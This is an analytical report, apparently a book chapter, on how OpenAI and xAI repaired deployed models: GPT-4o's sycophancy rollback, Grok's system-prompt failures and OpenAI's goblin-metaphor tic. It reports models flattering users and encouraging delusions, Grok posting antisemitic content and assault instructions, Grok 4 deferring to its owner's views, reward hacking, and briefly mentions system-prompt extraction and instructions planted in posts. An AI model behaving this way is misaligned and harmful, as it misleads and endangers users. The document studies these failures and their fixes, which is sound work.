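GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better choices about when to save memories of a user, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the update improved "both intelligence and personality". He also admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

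Users soon posted examples. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) describes a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT called genius and worth a $30,000 investment. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised their clarity. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

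By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to act. It changed the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday. On Tuesday, Altman announced that free users already had the earlier version and that paying users would get it later that day. The prompt edit took hours and the rollback about a day. Most of the delay came earlier, because OpenAI spent the first two days after the release watching how people used the model.

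### A reward for being liked

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

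The earlier example with two possible answers shows how a new signal can weaken the effect of an old one without altering it. With β still at 0.5, suppose the main signal scores the candid answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.5, so that training reduces flattery from 30 per cent to about 14. If the developer adds a thumbs-up signal that gives 1.0 to the flattering answer only, the totals become 1.5 for the flattering answer and 1.0 for the candid one, and the trained model flatters 54 per cent of the time. The main signal still scores the candid answer 0.5 higher, but the new signal scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. With half the coefficient on the new signal, the totals would tie and flattery would stay at 30 per cent.

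OpenAI has not published the real coefficients, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fault came from the thumbs-up data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. ChatGPT's memory of users may also have contributed. OpenAI saw cases in which it made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened in general.

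The mistake closely resembles the one Facebook made with emoji reactions in 2017. Both companies rewarded a reaction that was easy to count and got more of whatever provoked it.

### Why the tests missed it

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, each trained slightly differently. They took the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them on a small share of users in A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen groups. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

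These A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with people's preferences between two answers and their patterns of use. The new reward signal was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Facebook had the same problem when it used its "meaningful social interactions" metric both to rank posts and to judge changes to the ranking.

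A click also records only a first reaction. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for comments on an outline and being told that her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A thumbs-up from the first few minutes would have counted in the model's favour, and the data would not have included her later doubts.

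Results from OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before any user sees it, mostly looked good. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the offline tests OpenAI required before a launch measured it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, so a flattering answer to a well-meaning user would pass.

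OpenAI wrote that some of the expert testers who tried the model by talking to it thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in these hands-on tests. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review. But if the employees are right, some staff had identified the fault before the launch and the company released HH anyway.

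OpenAI has said that it was wrong to launch the update and that it had trusted the positive results from users over its testers' impressions. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some versions early.

### The prompt edit and the two explanations

OpenAI kept ChatGPT's system prompt secret, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had tricked the model into revealing it both before and after the edit. Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's preferences over the conversation and to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The new one called for warmth with honesty and included the instruction "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

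Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced on X that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. If he was right, the fault lay in a few lines of text, and OpenAI had fixed it at serving time in one night. Others immediately doubted this explanation. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that once a company has trained a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and cannot be switched off. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, presented both explanations but reached no conclusion about which was right.

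OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the fault, and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback. Willison added this correction to his post, along with other observers' reports that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. Those reports are the strongest evidence against McLaughlin's version, because an instruction that was already there cannot by itself explain a sudden change in late April. That OpenAI still went ahead with the rollback also suggests that the edit had not solved the problem, although the company may have just wanted to be safe.

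The old phrase could still have made things worse. A model trained to win approval might respond to an instruction to match the user's mood by expressing enthusiasm for the user's bad idea, even if the previous version had only copied the user's tone. Running both versions of the model with both prompts would test this, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

OpenAI also did not publish a figure for the prompt edit's effect alone. It said the edit was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". The new prompt and the faulty model were in use together only from Sunday night until the rollback reached each user, a day or two at most. That was too short for users' reports to separate the effects of the two fixes. The missing measurement matters because this was the one period when users had the sycophantic model with just a prompt to correct it.

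Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that an attempt to teach a model not to flatter may only partly succeed, because the model may learn to avoid flattery only when people would notice it. VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, thought system prompts were too blunt for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully, and said the company was relying more on training. OpenAI still used prompts to adjust its models' general manner. In January 2026, for example, it edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, a later default model, to make it more conversational.

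Sunday's edit changed only ChatGPT's prompt. Developers whose software sends requests to OpenAI's models through its API write their own prompts. It is unclear whether the faulty version ever reached them. Neowin (2025) reported that it was available only in ChatGPT, but The Decoder wrote that the API name chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. If The Decoder was right, developers who used that name had to wait for the rollback or write a correction themselves.

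### What the rollback brought back

The quality of a rollback is limited by the quality of the version it restores. OpenAI had several earlier versions of GPT-4o to choose from, and its release notes describe what each was meant to add.

| GPT-4o update | Improvements claimed | Known faults of manner |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | More recent knowledge, better image analysis, stronger mathematics and science | More emoji, which OpenAI presented as a feature |
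| 27 March 2025 ("GG") | Cleaner code, closer attention to instructions, better grasp of what users mean | Sycophantic, though less conspicuously than HH |
| 25 April 2025 ("HH") | Better use of memory, stronger problem-solving | Severely sycophantic |

OpenAI went back to GG, which it described as having "more balanced responses". But Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. It had to accept or reject each version as a whole, so it accepted some sycophancy to keep those gains.

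Going back to GG, the earlier version, also meant losing any improvements from April's changes to memory and problem-solving. To keep them without the thumbs-up signal, OpenAI would have had to train and test a new version, which would have taken longer than a weekend.

Public evidence about the restored model is thin. After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). It said that she might be one metaphorically, but that no evidence supported a literal reading. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok told her no. One question to each chatbot is weak evidence of how often either flatters people. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, posting as sjadler (2025), asked on 8 May what tests for sycophancy would have revealed if OpenAI had run them, and whether the repair had worked. By then the developer Tim Duffy had made a public benchmark, syco-bench,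 for comparing models. OpenAI could have answered Adler's question by running one test on GG and HH and publishing both scores, but neither of its two accounts includes a score for either version.

Later events suggest that much of the problem remained. Shortly before it launched GPT-5 in August, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. This is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because detecting distress and avoiding flattery are different skills. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. They do not trace each case to a version of the model,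 and their count cannot show how much harm OpenAI would have avoided by rolling back to a version from before March.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley wrote at the time that people were complaining because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". HH praised jokes as if they were serious business plans, and users noticed within hours. GG had flattered them more plausibly for a month without a comparable outcry. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on complaints to find it. Complaints fell away once the flattery was harder to see, which helps explain why the repair went no further.

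### Where a rollback cannot help

Five weeks later, on 6 June 2025, OpenAI did another rollback with less trouble. It withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, that it had deployed less than a week before to improve the length of answers. Its automatic monitoring had detected an increase in answers flagged for their content. A rollback suits cases like this one, where the fault is recent, monitoring already tracks it, and little is lost by removing the update. It would be far less useful against a disposition that had been present in every version for a year, because no stored version would be free of it.

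Some of ChatGPT's settings are outside the model weights, and OpenAI can restore them one at a time. In January 2026, for example, it accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a problem in "Extended" mode. It restored the old value on 4 February but kept a separate, deliberate reduction in "Standard" mode. GPT-4o's flattery did not depend on any such setting.

A rollback also affects only the copies that the company runs. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's weights on its own servers, so it could change the model for every ChatGPT user. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. If either had been as sycophantic as HH, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

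VentureBeat saw holding the weights as attractive to businesses, because a supplier could not then make their assistant sycophantic overnight. A company that held its model's weights would have escaped the April update. It would also have to find and fix the model's faults itself, and a business with no test for sycophancy is no better placed to catch it than OpenAI was. For businesses that keep renting models, VentureBeat suggested contracts that give them control over system prompts and the right to audit the model's behaviour. These terms would help a customer respond to a bad update but would not let it order a rollback.

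Replacing the model also leaves past conversations unchanged. Someone whom HH had encouraged to stop a treatment or invest their savings would get more cautious advice after the rollback only if they asked again. OpenAI did not announce a way to find such people and warn them.

### Removing GPT-4o

OpenAI's release notes list only one change to GPT-4o between the rollback and August, an edit to its system instructions about generating images. The next large change to ChatGPT's manner came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more ready to challenge delusional thinking.

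Users received no warning. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, its old models disappeared and its GPT-4o conversations continued with GPT-5. Many users were furious. One Reddit user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes and was quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some customers stopped paying.

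Altman gave way within about a day and promised to bring back GPT-4o. Platformer dates the promise to Sunday 10 August, but Willison recorded it on Friday the 8th, six minutes after Altman posted it on Reddit. By the 12th, all paying users could select GPT-4o again. GPT-5 remained the default, although *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says OpenAI restored GPT-4o as the default for paying users. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

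Users protested for several reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as friendship or companionship, and 6 per cent combined this with dependence on it for work. Other users objected that they had spent months fitting GPT-4o into their work and lost it overnight, or that paying customers should be able to choose their model. Because the posts came from a campaign, these figures do not show how common attachment was among ChatGPT users as a whole. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English, and in both languages people described losing a friend or companion.

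*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who regards this attachment as a safety problem, because a model trained to be emotionally attuned may lead its users to oppose its removal. This can happen without any intent on the model's part. Training rewards answers that people like, some people come to depend on them, and the company then loses customers if it withdraws the model. The researcher's argument is good but incomplete, because it treats all attachment alike. A writer who prefers GPT-4o's style for fiction has a reasonable complaint, the same one people would have if a company withdrew any other tool they had learned to use well.

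Changes to feeds provoke much less of this. When Facebook reduced the value of an angry reaction, most users had no way of knowing, and nobody could have grown attached to the old value. Publishers who depended on the ranking did protest, for commercial reasons. Users know an assistant as one thing with a name and a manner, and a new version changes all of it at once. OpenAI drew attention to this at the launch of GPT-5 by having GPT-4o write its own eulogy (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026).

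OpenAI responded to the protest partly by changing the replacement model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) quotes Altman's promise in October of a version that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o" and would be friendly or use many emoji if the user wanted that. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the change. That month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent before the end of the year. OpenAI said it had by then reduced the serious mental health risks, and a model can be warm without giving false praise. Still, the pressure to win back GPT-4o's admirers pushed OpenAI towards the kind of behaviour it had rolled back in April.

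On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o a second time, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it was doing this because newer models now offered the warmth and support for creative work that people had missed, and because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the demand look smaller than it was. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted them, the share among people who had the option was higher. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1 per cent of them is 800,000 people. Fifteen days was also a short time to call plenty of notice, though business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

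*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users spent the two weeks trying to build substitutes. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4o remained available through the API, but on 17 February it withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for the version that ChatGPT had used. The newest GPT-4o still available through the API dates from November 2024, before the March 2025 update that many of these users had come to know. In March 2025 OpenAI had said that it planned to bring that update's improvements to a permanent, dated version, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* found that it had not done so by August 2026. OpenAI may still hold the weights, but nobody else can now run the model it restored in April 2025, whether to keep using it or to measure how sycophantic it was.

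## Grok's system-prompt failures and repairs in 2025

GPT-4o's flattery was in its model weights, so a new system prompt could at best suppress it. In the months after that episode, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two public failures caused by the text given to the model. Both involved @grok, an account on X that replies when a user mentions it in a post. Each reply depends on the Grok model's weights and on the text the model receives: xAI's system prompt, the post and its thread, and any search results.

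xAI can change the system prompt in moments, and in early 2025 a single employee could too. That February, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI. In a post that Willison preserved, Babuschkin wrote that the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

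### The unauthorised change of May 2025

Someone altered @grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to the xAI statement quoted by Neowin. The bot began telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, a Wall Street Journal report (Saeedy, 2025), mentions one such question, about the roster of the New York Knicks basketball team. The false claims continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

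xAI explained itself on 16 May. In the wording given by IT-Online, the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against the company's policies. Whoever made it had got round the existing review of prompt changes, and xAI did not name the person. The company promised further checks so that no employee could edit the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. It also began publishing its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

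The repair was quick and seems to have been complete for the South African replies. It is less clear whether the same edit also led Grok to question the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, which it did around that time. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. Outsiders cannot settle this because, as Kröger and Barkett (2025) point out in *Don't Change My View*, xAI never published the altered prompt.

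### The instructions added in July 2025

The next change began with a complaint from Musk. In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been "more frequent and deadly". Musk called this "objectively false", although several studies support at least the claim that it was deadlier, and wrote that he was working on it. On 6 July xAI uploaded rewritten prompts to GitHub. They instructed Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them, and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. Fortune (2025) reported on the morning of 8 July that users had noticed a tilt to the right. Grok had told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

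Later that day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without prompting from users. It also gave instructions for breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, and assaulting him. xAI switched the bot off in mid-afternoon, California time.

Late on 11 July the company published an apology and a technical account, most of which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a code update upstream of the model had started adding a set of discarded instructions to what @grok received. They stayed active for 16 hours. To find the harmful lines xAI used ablation, which means taking parts out and checking whether the behaviour stops. It blamed three:

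- a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- an instruction to pick up the tone of the post it was answering and write in the same way;
- an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post had already said.

xAI said these lines led the model to prioritize being engaging over its other instructions. If a thread already contained hate speech, matching its tone meant producing more. OpenAI had also instructed ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe" in an old system prompt, but ChatGPT mostly talks to one person at a time, while @grok took its tone from public threads that anyone could join.

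xAI deleted the added instructions, rebuilt the surrounding code and tested the bot on simulated versions of the threads that had set it off. Deleting text takes no time, so most of the delay before the bot resumed probably went on finding the right lines and on testing.

This account may be incomplete. Willison found that the line about offending people never appeared in the prompts xAI had published. He had first suspected the two lines from 6 July, and xAI did remove the one about politically incorrect claims on the night of 8 July. But xAI soon restored the permission to be politically incorrect, so it evidently did not consider that line the main cause. The Daily Dot also found that users were sharing strange replies dating back to 5 July, two days before the update that xAI blamed, though those may have come from a milder fault with a different cause.

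### Faults in the prompt and faults in the weights

For any fault, let F(s) be the share of answers that show it under system prompt s, and F(0) the share with no system prompt. The prompt contributes F(s) − F(0), which is the amount that deleting it removes. F(0) comes from the weights, at least when nothing else in the model's input contributes to the fault.

Suppose a bot writes hateful replies in 50 of every 10,000 cases with a harmful line in its prompt, and in 1 without it. Deleting the line removes the cause of 49 of the 50. Now suppose another bot repeats its owner's opinions in 3,000 of every 10,000 answers with no prompt at all, and a new instruction reduces this to 100. The improvement is just as large to a user, but the instruction only suppresses the habit, which returns whenever the model runs without the instruction.

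The July posts look mostly like the first case. xAI said that the underlying language model was not responsible and that no other service built on it was affected. If that is right, the same weights behaved acceptably without the added text. The May replies are a clearer example, since the weights alone would not explain why Grok discussed South Africa in reply to questions about basketball for only a few hours on a Wednesday.

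Ian Bicking, a programmer quoted by Willison, thought it credulous to blame the July posts on a prompt, arguing that a small edit cannot push other companies' models into Nazism. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also concluded that Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably played a part. Bicking's claim about other models is stronger than his evidence, but his point about Grok is good. How much harm a line in a prompt can do depends on how the model has learned to respond to such lines. With a more resistant model, the same instructions might have produced 2 hateful replies in 10,000 instead of 50. Deleting the instructions stopped the posts but left Grok as susceptible as before to another careless instruction.

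xAI also does not write all of the text. In February 2025 Willison described how a user had planted instructions in a post on X, so that Grok answered any question containing a certain made-up word with a haiku. A repair to the system prompt cannot delete what other people post.

The third fault that summer appeared in Grok 4, which xAI released on the night of 9 July. Users soon saw that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up what Musk had written. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the system prompt contained no instruction to do this. Willison explained the searches as the model's attempt to match its opinion to the company's, since it could identify xAI as its developer.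 xAI later confirmed this explanation in substance.

xAI had no line to delete from the prompt, so it had to add one. By 15 July the prompt included an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI wrote in a comment in the prompt file that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so it regarded the new text as a stopgap.

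Grok 4 also had trouble when people asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found the joke that it was called MechaHitler. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and later tightened the wording. Deleting the harmful lines on 8 July had not removed the posts and jokes already on the web, and a newer model found them within days.

### Musk on the limits of the prompt

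On 12 July, a day after xAI had said the language model was not to blame, Musk gave a different view. In a post reproduced by Maginative, he complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model, V7, to be much better. A foundation model is the large general model from which a company makes its assistant, so he expected the improvement to come from training.

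The two statements can both be true because they concern different faults. A few lines in the system prompt had triggered the antisemitic posts, and xAI could remove those lines. Grok was already giving the answers Musk considered too progressive before anyone wrote them. Musk also decided what counted as garbage, and the answer he used as an example in June had research behind it. Regardless of his politics, an operator who dislikes a tendency the model learned in training has no prompt line to remove and can only add lines to counter it.

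Musk's remark is his own account of an afternoon or so of trial and error, without measurements. The New York Times later tested a similar claim. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used xAI's API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. Replaying the prompts this way isolates their effect much better than collecting old posts does.

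The prompts had large effects on Grok's answers. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Asked how many genders there are, it answered "potentially infinite" on 8 July and two on 11 July, when it was under instructions not to trust the mainstream media blindly.

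The Times, quoted by FlowingData (2025), reported that by 11 July xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right, as intended, on more than half of the questions (at least 21), mainly those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third (around 14), mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. xAI could not reliably predict even the direction of an edit's effect from one topic to the next.

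The Times also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the public bot's instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The public bot's slant to the right therefore came largely from its prompt, and deleting text from the prompt would have removed it. But Musk objected to the neutral answers, which a prompt could only suppress without changing the underlying model.

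Individual answers were still easy to change. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk replied that he would "fix that by morning". New England Public Media (2025) reports that the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. At Facebook, the settings that let staff restore protections in an afternoon also let executives remove them, and a system prompt is at least as easy to change in either direction. The review process that xAI had tightened in May guarded against employees acting alone, but it did not constrain the company's owner.

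### Checking a prompt from outside

Because xAI published Grok's prompts, Saeedy could date the July edits from the GitHub record, and the Times could rerun old versions. The prompts were still on xAI's GitHub page in October 2025, but the company updated the collection by hand, and it had never included the three lines xAI blamed for its worst failure. Willison recommended updating the collection automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would probably still have missed the July lines, because an upstream program attached them separately.

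Kröger and Barkett tried to detect changes from the answers alone. Their method, adapted from earlier work on stolen prompts, is to put the same questions to a model several times on each of two occasions. A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The test averages the numbers for each occasion and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the occasions many times, repeating the measurement after each shuffle. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce averages as dissimilar as the original pair, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance and the test reports a change.

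They tried this on Grok 4 with its published prompt and with a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian outlook. The test classified all 50 comparisons correctly, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without. This was an easy trial because it used a single, quite strong alteration. The method can also be triggered by a harmless typing error in the prompt. It shows that the answers have changed but not in which direction, and it cannot distinguish an edited prompt from a retrained model. Still, an outsider who ran it every hour would probably have noticed the May change the same morning.

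### What later versions show

xAI has trained several models since July 2025, but there seems to be no public test of whether V7 removed what Musk objected to. The best evidence on later versions comes from Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, who ran 7,500 scripted conversations with assistants from six developers. In each, an imaginary user revealed a political view in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer.

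On abortion, Grok 3 shifted its answers towards the user's views, whether the user was liberal or conservative. Grok 4.3 did this only for conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. It also shifted towards conservative users on gun control, though they had expressed no view on it. The average position on abortion stayed about the same between the two versions, so a test like the Times's, in which the user reveals no views, could easily have missed the change.

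Timoneda warns that outsiders usually cannot tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced such behaviour. Because he used Grok 4.3 through the API, where the public bot's instructions do not apply, training is the more likely source. If so, businesses that build on the model get the new tendency too.

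## OpenAI's prompt ban on its models' goblin habit

Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. For example, a model might call a bug in a program a gremlin. The habit was mostly harmless, and some users enjoyed it. It came from training, and OpenAI used a prompt to limit it in one product. Grok's worst posts in 2025, by contrast, came from lines in its prompt, which xAI could delete. OpenAI also published measurements of how the habit arose, which it had not done for GPT-4o's flattery.

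### Finding the source

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare. The company was not alarmed, and it acknowledges that the habit may have started before the launch.

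The rise was much steeper with GPT-5.4, which was in use by March 2026. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and in the system prompt for "Nerdy", OpenAI told the model to be a playful mentor who undercut pretension. PC Gamer's *where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions of goblins rose by 3,881 per cent under Nerdy, 737 per cent under Quirky, 265 per cent under Friendly and 64 per cent under the default personality. Mentions fell only under Efficient and Professional.

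Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere. Mentions had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training and not just the playful prompt, which might draw playful words from any model.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that models had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

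Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been livelier in other ways, so the signal may have favoured either the word itself or the kind of answer it tends to appear in. Rescoring the same answers with "goblin" replaced by a plainer word would show which. Training would have made the word more common in either case.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the prompt. In the ideal formula for reinforcement learning, a reward given under one prompt changes nothing under another, so mentions should have risen only in samples with the Nerdy prompt.

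The formula fails here because a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose creature words appear in 80 of every 10,000 answers with the Nerdy prompt and in 1 of every 10,000 without it. Training might strengthen only the link between the prompt and the words, which would leave the second figure at 1, or it might make the words more likely everywhere. If it tripled their frequency everywhere, the figures would become 240 and 3. The proportional rise would be the same in ordinary conversations, but it would add only two answers in 10,000. OpenAI's measurements look like this second case.

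The evidence from live conversations is less clear. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew about fortyfold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under the default personality. Different users, different personality prompts and later stages of training could all have contributed to the gap. The habit probably did spread, though unevenly, and prompts that asked for a plain style may have limited it.

OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written answers in training made the spread worse. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful answers happen to contain "goblin", so the word becomes more common in rollouts, the practice answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers then use some rollouts as examples for a model to imitate, and these examples don't have to include the Nerdy prompt. The model learns to use the word more readily, and the next round of rewards reinforces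 it further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Reusing answers also weakens the penalty meant to stop a model drifting. With β at 0.5, an extra reward of 0.1 for answers containing "goblin" makes the word about 1.22 times as common (e^0.2) if it was rare to begin with. More training with the same reward and reference model does not increase its frequency further. But if the rewarded answers are used to train the next reference model, that model already uses the word more often, and the next round multiplies its frequency again. After four such rounds the word would be more than twice as common. OpenAI has not published its real rewards, so these numbers only illustrate how the effect can build up.

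Verbal habits can set in early in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records when shortcuts to a high score became established in controlled training runs. In a run on medical conversations, a shortcut involving tone set in at about step 68 and one involving wording at about step 91, but praise for the model's own answer did not set in until about step 460. Varying the threshold for "established" shifted the onset of the wording shortcut by only four steps, so it must have appeared abruptly.

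A developer who watches for such habits can respond before releasing the model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes adding a penalty to the reward whenever a new tic appears. In a run that trained a model for supportive, therapy-like conversations, the penalties covered over-elaborate restatements of what the person had said (from step 117), asides between dashes (step 152) and unrequested explanations of why a technique works (step 162). More penalties followed until at least step 187, which suggests that new tics kept appearing during training.

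Developers cannot yet count on a rewarded behaviour staying where the reward applied. Other researchers are trying to keep trained traits tied to the condition in which the model learned them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to tie them to a special label that users cannot type, rather than to an ordinary prompt like Nerdy's. In models that had learned to cheat to get a reward, the trait spread beyond that condition less than with similar methods, but more than with a different technique. The method failed on two other tasks, and in one of them the models agreed with wrong answers more often than under an older method.

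### Three repairs

In mid-March OpenAI made a serving-time fix by retiring the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If every Nerdy conversation had moved to a personality that mentioned goblins at the average rate of the others, about two thirds of all goblin mentions would have disappeared. Users who liked Nerdy lost it, including any who didn't mind the goblin mentions.

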